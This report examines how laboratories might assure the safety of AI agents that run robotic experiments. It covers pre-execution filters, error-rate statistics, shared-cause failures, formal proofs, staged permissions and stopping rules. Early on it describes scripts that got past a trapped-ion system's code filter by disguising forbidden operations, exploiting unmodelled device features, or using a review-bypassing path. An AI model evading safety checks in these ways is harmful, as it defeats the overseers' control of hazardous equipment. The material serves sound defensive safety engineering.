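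VERID's rules also cover dangerous combinations of chemicals, but the experiments used food dye and water, so those rules could not be tested. Screening for hazardous DNA is still only planned.

The trapped-ion system got the most demanding test. Its agent writes code that controls lasers and electronics. A filter runs each script in a simulation and compares every operation with the limits for the device it controls. If the script passes, the filter issues a single-use permission tied to that request. A person has to approve actions that could cause irreversible damage. The filter accepted all 631 ordinary calibration scripts in the test and blocked every direct attempt to push a listed device past its limit.

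Some of the other scripts got through because their writers disguised forbidden operations, used device features that the simulation did not model, or ran code through a separate path that skipped the review. The team had left that path open so the agent could work efficiently. Every script that evaded the code check used indirect programming that never appeared in the ordinary calibration scripts. This is reassuring about accidents, since an agent is unlikely to hide a command by mistake.

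Wrong settings are a more likely cause of accidents. If the operator tightens a limit, the filter can still accept a script it approved under the old one until someone cancels that approval. Wang and colleagues also say in one place that the filter blocks scripts that use unlisted devices, and in another that it lets them pass. A laboratory that adopts the design should check which its own version does.

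### What one more safeguard is worth

Suppose the cloud laboratory adds a filter that checks the agent's plans and misses one dangerous error in 100. If the filter's failures are unrelated to those of the agent, enclosures and interlocks, the agent's maximum error rate becomes 100 times looser:

0.000025 / 0.01 = 0.0025

This raises the limit from 2.5 dangerous errors in 100,000 runs to 2.5 in 1,000. By the rule of three, the laboratory could verify the new limit with 1,200 error-free runs, which would take about three weeks. It would also have to test the filter on about 300 planted errors, and the filter would have to stop them all. As with the weighted trials, combining two 95 percent bounds guarantees only 90 percent confidence in the result.

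The laboratory would then depend heavily on the filter. An agent that barely met the new limit would make about 50 dangerous errors a year. The filter would miss one every two years, and the older safeguards would stop 49 out of 50 of those, bringing the rate back to one serious exposure in 100 years. If the filter stopped working without anyone noticing, the laboratory could expect a serious exposure every year. The agent's work should therefore halt automatically whenever the filter is down.

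Process plants assume that an ordinary control system reduces risk by at most a factor of ten. If the filter wasn't built to a safety standard, the same cap might apply to it, and the agent's limit would then be 2.5 in 10,000.

Shared causes matter more. Suppose a proportion *s* of the agent's dangerous errors always defeat the filter too, perhaps because both rely on the same wrong record, and the filter misses a proportion *q* of the rest. The share that gets through is

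*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*

If *s* is one tenth and *q* is 1 in 100, the filter lets through 10.9 percent of dangerous errors, and the agent's limit is only about 2.3 in 10,000.

| Share of the agent's dangerous errors that also defeat the filter | Agent's maximum error rate | Error-free runs needed | Time at 20,000 runs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 in 1,000 | 1,200 | 3 weeks |
| 1% | 1.3 in 1,000 | 2,400 | 6 weeks |
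| 10% | 2.3 in 10,000 | 13,000 | 8 months |
| 50% | 5 in 100,000 | 61,000 | 3 years |
| All | 2.5 in 100,000 | 120,000 | 6 years |

Improving the filter's own rules would hardly help in the 10 percent case. Even if *q* fell to zero, the limit would rise only from 2.3 to 2.5 in 10,000. Giving the filter its own source of information would help much more, because that could reduce *s*.

The 300 planted errors might not reveal the problem. Staff will probably plant errors they can imagine, such as a volume that is too large, and the filter may catch all of them while missing the errors it shares with the agent. Using only the agent's own mistakes would remove this bias but lose the time saved by planting errors. An agent that makes 2.5 dangerous errors in 1,000 plans would have to write about 120,000 plans to produce 300 of them.

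A smaller sample of real errors would still be useful. If the filter let through 10.9 percent of the agent's dangerous errors, a sample of 30 would have a 97 percent chance of including at least one that the filter let through. The agent would need to write about 12,000 plans to produce 30 such errors. It could write them without using the robots, but specialists would have to find the errors.

Agents built on the same model often fail together. The gate in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) used GPT-4o to help judge whether a robot's task was safe, so it would be a weaker check on a planner that also used GPT-4o. *AEGIS* (2026), a system for pipetting robots, combines checks on the code with monitoring of what the robot physically does. A camera may reveal an empty pipette tip even when the code looks fine, and a code check may catch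 a wrong volume that looks normal on camera.

Robots in nuclear plants need the same separation. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) describes a collision-avoidance system that can be completely independent of the robot's machine-learning components. A second, independent sensor detects collisions, so the safety claim does not depend on the first sensor.

### Errors that stay within every limit

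For many biosafety hazards, software has to rely on the label on a tube. If a tube labelled as killed virus contains live virus, the agent may write a plan that would be suitable for killed virus. That plan passes the checks because it fits the schema, uses an approved method and shows no spill in simulation. Adding more checks that rely on the same label would not catch the error.

An unrecognized hazard is even harder to guard against, because nobody has written a limit for it. A customer might send a sample containing a pathogen that no one has identified. A known sample can also become more dangerous during an experiment. A tube with a few bacteria on Monday may contain billions by Wednesday, with no change in volume. VERID's simulation tracks volumes, pipette tips, positions and elapsed time, none of which would show this growth by itself.

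Several safe actions can also add up to a dangerous one. In the trapped-ion system, several laser channels might each stay within their limits while their combined power is too high, unless the operator also limits the total. In a biology laboratory, 50 runs that each grew 200 milliliters of bacteria would all meet a limit of one liter per run but together produce ten liters.

When a sample may be mislabeled, the most dependable limits are those that work whatever the sample contains. A sealed cabinet, for example, keeps a live virus contained even if the label is wrong. A laboratory could treat every incoming sample as live and keep it in containment until an independent test showed otherwise. After inactivating a sample, it could check that nothing grows from a small portion before releasing the rest. Such tests may miss a few surviving microbes, and they can take days, which would slow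 some of the work that automation is supposed to speed up.

A person can also check the materials once instead of approving every run. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), the robot cannot start a campaign until a technician has completed the setup in person at the robot's computer. The technician can look at the actual tubes there and would catch one in the wrong position, but would miss a labeling error if they relied on the label.

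Zhang and colleagues write that biosafety hazards outside their software's written limits need separate controls and human approval. But the software may not detect such a hazard. A rule that sends only detected hazards to a person would miss a mislabelled tube, so a laboratory would need to have a person check every sample of uncertain origin, including those that look harmless.

### What a proof can cover

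Some checking software is simple enough for engineers to prove that it follows its rules. In model checking, they write a rule in formal logic, and a program searches every state that a model of the software can reach for violations. A cloud laboratory could use this method to prove that its filter never releases a plan to move a sample marked "live" out of containment before the log shows a completed inactivation step. Such a proof would be much stronger than 300 clean tests because it would cover every case in the model.

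The proof would not show that the tube's contents matched the record, that the treatment killed the virus or that the thermometer was accurate. In the earlier calculation, the proof could bring *q* close to zero but would leave *s* unchanged, so the laboratory would gain little if shared causes were the main problem.

It also would not show that the engineers had written the right rule. Even a rule that sounds clear, such as "Inactivate the sample before moving it", requires someone to decide which treatments count and for what volumes. *LabGuard* (2026) describes a system that turns laboratory rules written in ordinary language into software that monitors a robot. Its developers tested it only in a virtual laboratory and say that the results do not establish safety in a real one.

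Model checking also becomes harder as the software grows, because even 40 yes-or-no conditions have more than a trillion combinations. *Safe-SDL* notes that engineers have to approximate continuous quantities, such as temperature, so the real system may behave differently from the model they verified. The verified part is usually small, and the sensor drivers and communication software around it often get only ordinary testing.

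The agent's own code is much harder to verify than a fixed filter. If a script takes 20 measurements and each result selects one of two branches, the script has more than a million paths. If a measurement also decides how many times the script repeats a step, no general method can determine whether every such script will finish. The trapped-ion filter simulates only one path, on which the light detector always counts zero photons. It is therefore meant to reject scripts whose later actions depend on a measurement, but a script that expresses this dependence indirectly can get through.

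Wang and colleagues propose replacing their list of forbidden commands with a list of permitted ones. The filter would reject unfamiliar code by default, including some that is safe. A laboratory could apply the same idea to its most hazardous steps by letting the agent choose only from a few verified procedures, each with a narrow range of settings. Engineers could prove much more about those procedures than about code the agent had just written, but the agent could no longer improve an inactivation method or adapt it to an unusual sample.

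## What should a permission to run unsupervised contain, and when should it lapse?

A laboratory that lets an agent work without sign-off should put the permission in writing, because its evidence of the agent's reliability covers only certain work, done by one version of the agent with particular safeguards. If one of these changes and nobody records it, staff can't tell whether the permission still holds. The hypothetical cloud laboratory's permission to inactivate one virus might look like this.

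| Part | What the laboratory might write |
|---|---|
| Operating envelope | One virus, one validated heat treatment, up to a milliliter, two named robots |
| Version | The exact model, instructions, tools and filter rules that staff tested |
| Evidence | The safety case, with the failed trials and the counter-case |
| Remaining safeguards | Sealed cabinet, interlocks and filter, with the date of each one's last test |
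| Duty to stop and ask | The agent halts if a label is missing, a sensor contradicts the record or a step is not on the approved list |
| Monitoring | Staff read the log of every hazardous run within two days |
| Incident reporting | Dangerous errors go to the biosafety officer the same day, near misses every week |
| Responsibility | One named scientist, a deputy and an expiry date |

The permission should require the agent to stop and ask under conditions that software can check, since agents are poor at telling which of their own answers are wrong. It should also specify a safe way to wait, because a culture keeps growing while the agent waits for a reply.

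For monitoring, Salako and Muhammad describe logging the software version, inputs and operating conditions of every decision. Someone then judges each decision by a rule fixed in advance, without relying on the software's own score. In their driving example, they treat even neighboring speed ranges separately. A laboratory could likewise separate its runs by volume, so that a good record with small tubes does not count as evidence about large ones.

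Responsibility can easily become unclear in a cloud laboratory, where the customer and the operator may each assume that the other is checking. US rules already give specific duties to the principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project. According to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026), these include reporting needlesticks, losses of containment and spills of high-risk material outside a safety cabinet. An investigator who has not seen an agent's plan could plausibly deny responsibility for it. The permission should therefore state that whoever signed the limits is responsible for every run within them.

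### Four stages

A laboratory can hand over control in four stages, starting with shadow operation. The second stage is per-run sign-off, when the agent first has to deal with the results of its own decisions. Errors that reviewers catch should still count against the agent, because no reviewer will catch such errors later. The third stage is campaign approval. The last is sampled audit, in which the agent starts campaigns within standing limits and staff read some of the logs afterwards.

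A random audit is a weak check on rare errors. If the cloud laboratory's staff read a random 5 percent of its logs, and its agent made dangerous errors right at the limit of one in 40,000 runs, they would find one about every 40 years. But if only 5 percent of the runs involve anything hazardous, staff could read all 1,000 of those logs each year for about $50,000, at $50 each, and sample only the logs of harmless runs.

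### How much freedom a clean record supports

An agent that passes its tests may still be unsafe, because the tests or the reasoning behind them may be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show that this doubt dominates the risk when a system is new. If an assessor has confidence *P* that the failure rate is at most *q*<sub>L</sub>, and it could otherwise be as high as *q*<sub>H</sub>, the average risk on the next occasion is at most

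*P* × *q*<sub>L</sub> + (1 − *P*) × *q*<sub>H</sub>

Suppose the cloud laboratory is 95 percent confident that its agent meets the limit, but the rate could be 1 in 100 if the safety case is wrong. The average risk is then about 1 in 1,900 per run, 21 times the limit. A better agent would hardly change this figure, because nearly all of it comes from the 5 percent chance that the safety case is wrong.

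Clean runs quickly reduce the worst-case average error rate, because a very bad agent soon makes a dangerous error. If the laboratory starts with 80 percent confidence that its agent makes a dangerous error at most once in a million runs, the worst-case average falls to 1 in 40,000 after about 3,500 clean runs, or nine weeks. If it starts with 50 percent confidence, reaching the same level takes 11,500 clean runs, or seven months. The laboratory can collect these runs in shadow operation and under sign-off, before it removes any human check.

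With the same 80 percent starting belief, the laboratory would need 65,000 clean runs to be 95 percent confident that the agent meets the limit. After 3,500 clean runs, the chance that the agent exceeds the limit could still be 19 percent. The shorter test is enough only for a laboratory that cares about the average risk and will keep watching for errors.

The next decision is how far to expand. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, studied the common practice of starting small and expanding as safe operation accumulates, which they call confidence bootstrapping. Their method limits each stage to the amount of work that the record so far can support. Suppose the assessor has confidence *P* that the system never fails, and that a faulty system would fail at some unknown rate *q*. After *n* clean runs, the chance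 of at least one failure in the next *m* is

(1 − *P*)[(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*+*m*</sup>] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

The assessor uses whichever *q* makes this largest. A system with a very high failure rate would probably have failed already, and one with a very low rate will probably get through the next stage too, so the worst case lies in between. The length of the next stage depends on the assessor's starting confidence.

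| Next stage, compared with all the clean runs so far | Starting confidence needed for a 90% chance of no failure | For a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as long | 80% | 90% |
| Equally long | 67% | 82% |
| Half as long | 52% | 72% |
| A fifth as long | 26% | 50% |

With 80 percent starting confidence, the cloud laboratory could follow its 3,500 clean runs with 10,500 under campaign approval, which would take about six months. If it stopped at the first dangerous error, and its safeguards caught 49 out of 50 such errors, the chance of a serious exposure in those six months would be at most about 1 in 500, below the 1 in 190 or so that the laboratory tolerates. If those runs were also clean, the laboratory could allow 42,000 more. At that point, assuming a perfect agent becomes too generous, because even an agent that errs once in a million runs has a 4 percent chance of an error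 in 42,000.

A clean record supports less future operating time when the operator adds robots. A clean year that would support three more years of work with a fixed number of robots supports only one more if the operator keeps adding identical robots at a steady rate. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, the record of a car fleet that has grown steadily for five years supports another 7.2 years of operation, or 5.8 if production of new cars doubles.

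*SCSC Talk* (2022), a seminar on driverless cars, raised a serious objection to this approach. It argued that a company exposes the public to undue risk if it uses early accident-free driving to justify more driving, or if it releases software updates in phases. The talk proposed bootstrapping on the safety case instead. In a laboratory, this could mean expanding the agent's permission only while its operation matches the safety case's predictions. If the case predicted that the filter would refuse five plans a month and it refused 30, expansion would stop even if nobody had been hurt.

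The objection is weaker for work that a laboratory can first do in shadow operation or with harmless materials, because nobody outside the laboratory bears the early risk. It is stronger for errors that only real, unsupervised work would reveal, because a short stage limits the harm from them but doesn't remove it.

### Evidence for each severity class

No regulator has published a scale that matches the evidence an agent needs to the severity of its possible errors. The table below combines the arguments and calculations so far and grades work by the worst credible result of an error.

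| Worst credible result | Evidence | Human approval | Cloud laboratory's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wasted run | Ordinary success record | Budget and materials only | 300 clean runs show a rate below 1 in 100 |
| 2. Damaged instrument | Simulation, and tests of the limits on each instrument | Each campaign | 3,000 clean runs show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
| 3. False result | Control samples, repeat measurements and log checks | Each campaign, and again before anyone relies on a result for safety | None, because the harm depends on how people use the result |
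| 4. Exposure of staff | Shadow operation, planted errors, weighted trials, independent safeguards and a safety case | Each run at first, then each campaign, with every hazardous log read | Limit of 1 in 40,000, which takes 120,000 clean runs to show directly, or 1,200 with a good independent filter and 300 planted errors |
| 5. Harm outside the laboratory | All of the above, though no feasible test is long enough | Each run, by an independent reviewer | Limit of 1 in 4 million for a virus that spreads between people, which would take 600 years to show |

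The first two limits are only examples, since a laboratory can decide how many plates and robotic arms it is willing to lose. The large step between Classes 2 and 4 matters more, because a good record with sugars and dyes is almost no evidence of how an agent will perform in Class 4 work.

### When to suspend the permission

A laboratory should choose its stopping rules before unsupervised work begins, when nobody yet has a project to protect. The cloud laboratory could use these three rules.

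| What happens | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|
| One dangerous error | Restores sign-off for that kind of work until staff can explain the error |
| Two dangerous errors within 40,000 runs | Ends the permission and returns the agent to shadow operation |
| 11 near misses in a block of 2,000 runs | Restores sign-off for all work while staff investigate |

The first rule will sometimes stop a good agent, but this is a minor drawback because the work can continue with sign-off. Under Bishop and colleagues' method, a single failure also eliminates the confidence that justified the expansion.

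The second rule separates good agents from bad ones fairly well. Over 40,000 runs, or two years, an agent with a tenth of the maximum error rate would lose its permission in about one case in 200, and an agent exactly at the maximum would lose it in about one case in four. The illustrative agent that makes one dangerous error in 4,800 runs would almost certainly lose it, typically within about six months.

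The third rule exists because six months is a long time to run an unsafe agent. If less serious near misses are 100 times as common as dangerous errors, an agent at the limit will have about five in a five-week block of 2,000 runs. Chance alone would produce 11 or more in about one block in 73, or once in seven years. If the underlying rate tripled, it would trigger the rule within one block 88 percent of the time. A block with no near misses also deserves attention, because it would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time and may mean that staff have stopped reporting them.

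Some events should end unsupervised work the first time they happen. These include a failed filter, a gap in the logs, the departure of the named scientist and any error that could have released an infection outside the laboratory. After such an error, the operator should also warn other laboratories that use the same model.

Fixing the error should not restore the permission automatically, because the repaired agent is a new version.

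### New models, instruments and materials

A new model version should begin in shadow operation while the old one keeps its existing permission. If the new version needs 3,500 clean runs at the ordinary pace, a laboratory that updates every three months would spend nine weeks of each quarter on testing and have four left to use it. A laboratory that updates once a year would have 43 weeks. The laboratory could save time by testing the new version on stored requests whose correct safety steps staff already know. It could also agree on the test and pass mark in advance, as makers of medical AI do. If the developer withdraws the old version before the new one has passed, the laboratory should return to human sign-off.

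Carmakers also have to decide how much to retest after a software update. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, say that repeating full-scale road testing for every update is probably unaffordable. They recommend starting from an evidence-based expectation of safety and strengthening it with data from operation. A laboratory that follows this advice needs good stopping rules, because it will be relying on a version of its agent that it has only partly tested.

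A new instrument changes the agent's surroundings but not the agent, so some of the old evidence still counts. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated how much still counts when a driverless car moves from winter to summer driving. In their example, which assumed 90 percent confidence that summer was no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios could replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter evidence would add less and less.

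This method requires good reason to believe that the new conditions are no worse. A second robot of the same make might qualify, but a live virus would not if the earlier runs used only a harmless relative. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues left software updates to future work, so a laboratory should not apply their figure to a new model.

New materials should be outside the operating envelope until someone adds them. Whoever decides whether to add a material should consider its effect on everything else in the experiment, since even a harmless nutrient may need a new assessment if it lets a dangerous microbe grow much faster.

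### Who could decide, and what current rules require

In the United States, the obvious candidate is the institutional biosafety committee, a local body that reviews research with biological hazards. Current National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines require the committee to approve the risk assessment and containment level for many genetic experiments (NIH, 2024). The committee reviews projects in advance, so its approval is closer to campaign approval than to sign-off on each run.

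In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed extending the rules for genetic research to other biohazards, including natural microbes that cause disease in people. The comment period closed on October 19. The extended rules would cover all such biomedical laboratory research at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever pays for the project, and would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version. A cloud laboratory company that takes no NIH funding might still not be covered.

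NIH (2026) summarizes the main changes and lists no requirement specific to AI agents, but several of the proposals would be useful models for a permission.

- One committee member, or a few, could approve some lower-risk work for the whole committee, which the current rules forbid. A laboratory could use the same quick route when a campaign needs a small change to its limits, so that nobody has to bypass the approval step.
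- NIH would decide the first request to lower containment for microbes in the two most dangerous of its four risk groups, and local committees could approve later requests of a kind that NIH had already accepted. A national body could likewise review the first permission for an agent to do a hazardous type of work.
- Institutions would have to report any incident at the two highest biosafety levels to NIH, including potential exposures, and to publish even the minor reports that stay within the institution. Laboratories that share a model could learn from one another's accidents this way. But an agent's bad plan that a filter stops may not count as an incident at all, so the permission has to require those reports itself.

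The federal government is meanwhile paying for more autonomous laboratories. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), the executive order behind a national program to speed up science with AI, gave the Department of Energy 240 days, until July 2026, to review federal robotic laboratories and the technical and operational standards they need. It requires cybersecurity measures and the vetting of users, but sets no error rate or rule about sign-off. One project that the program funds will develop agents to run robotic laboratories "with minimal human involvement", according to Carnegie Mellon University's *connecting autonomous laboratories to speed scientific advancement*.

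Technical standards do not yet fill the gap. *Development of Standards to Support a Modular and Autonomous Laboratory Ecosystem*, from the US standards agency NIST, covers samples, instruments, data and algorithms, but not how reliable an agent must be. Funders could act sooner by making a written permission a condition of their grants. The National Science Foundation could do this in its program for a network of programmable cloud laboratories.

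The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, requires machines with self-evolving control systems to stay within a defined task and movement space. This resembles an operating envelope, but the regulation sets no error rate for experimental plans. A language model that stops learning before use may not count as self-evolving.

China's rules for pathogen laboratories are stricter in requiring at least two workers to carry out any experiment with highly pathogenic microbes together, so a run with nobody present would appear to break them. This requirement would not affect AutoDNA's demonstrations, which used only nucleic acids.

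Cloud laboratory operators know their equipment best and can stop a run fastest, but they earn money from every run. *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, by Canty, Bennett and colleagues, compares large central facilities with networks of small ones. A central facility may find certification easier but needs more certificates, or stricter ones. A small laboratory needs only the certificates for its own work but may struggle to afford the required safety equipment. The networks would also need periodic checks on their members.

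Insurers have a financial reason to be skeptical. Bishop and colleagues suggest that insurers could base premiums on a claim such as a 90 percent chance of no accidents in the next year, which is easier to support than a claim about a system's whole life. But insurers care about the losses they have to pay for, and an outbreak could cost far more than any policy covers. A public regulator should therefore make the decisions about Class 5 work.

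### Approving every departure or only the limits

Le Cong, a Stanford University scientist and co-founder of LabOS and MedOS, recommended in an interview with the biotechnology magazine GEN that an agent's instructions include the sentence "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." People would set the objectives and constraints, govern the risks and interpret the results, and the agent would handle routine execution. Cong compares this to a driverless car whose passenger chooses only the destination.

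The rule has an advantage over a list of forbidden actions because it also covers hazards nobody foresaw. It requires the agent to show that a step has approval. But a language model given the rule as an instruction may misread it or fail to follow it. Software that refuses any step missing from the protocol would enforce the same rule more reliably.

A harder problem is that written protocols omit steps. AutoDNA's agent closed the tube lids during incubation although its plan did not include this step, and Cong's rule would have made it wait for permission to take that sensible precaution. AutoLabs often failed to cool a hot rack when the instructions did not mention cooling. The rule would not have caught this failure, because the agent took no unlisted action. The rule works only if experts first write the safety steps into the protocol.

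The other approach is to approve limits and let the agent choose anything inside them. This suits a search through thousands of recipes, where every new mixture would otherwise need a person's approval. But it doesn't prevent errors that stay within every limit, such as applying a correct treatment to the wrong tube.

The two approaches converge if a protocol can state ranges as well as exact values. A laboratory could allow any sugar concentration up to a maximum but require approval for any change to an inactivation step. Reviewers would then see few requests, most of them important, and would be less likely to approve them out of habit.

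### Fixed numbers or case-by-case judgment

Numerical thresholds help people apply a rule consistently and make it harder for a laboratory to lower its standards after it has seen the results. By contrast, even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear that the vague wording of a recent US policy on risky pathogen research will make the rules less clear, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

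The argument for judgment is that many of the numbers already depend on judgments, such as the assessor's starting confidence. A committee that reads the failed plans may notice a pattern that no error rate would show, such as an agent that fails only with imported samples. But a committee can be swayed by a famous scientist or an urgent deadline.

Numbers are more dependable for suspending a permission than for granting one. Granting it takes judgment as well as data, because someone has to estimate how an agent will behave in work it has not yet done. Under the cloud laboratory's rules, staff only have to count past errors to suspend it, and a manager who disagrees with the count should not be able to overrule it.
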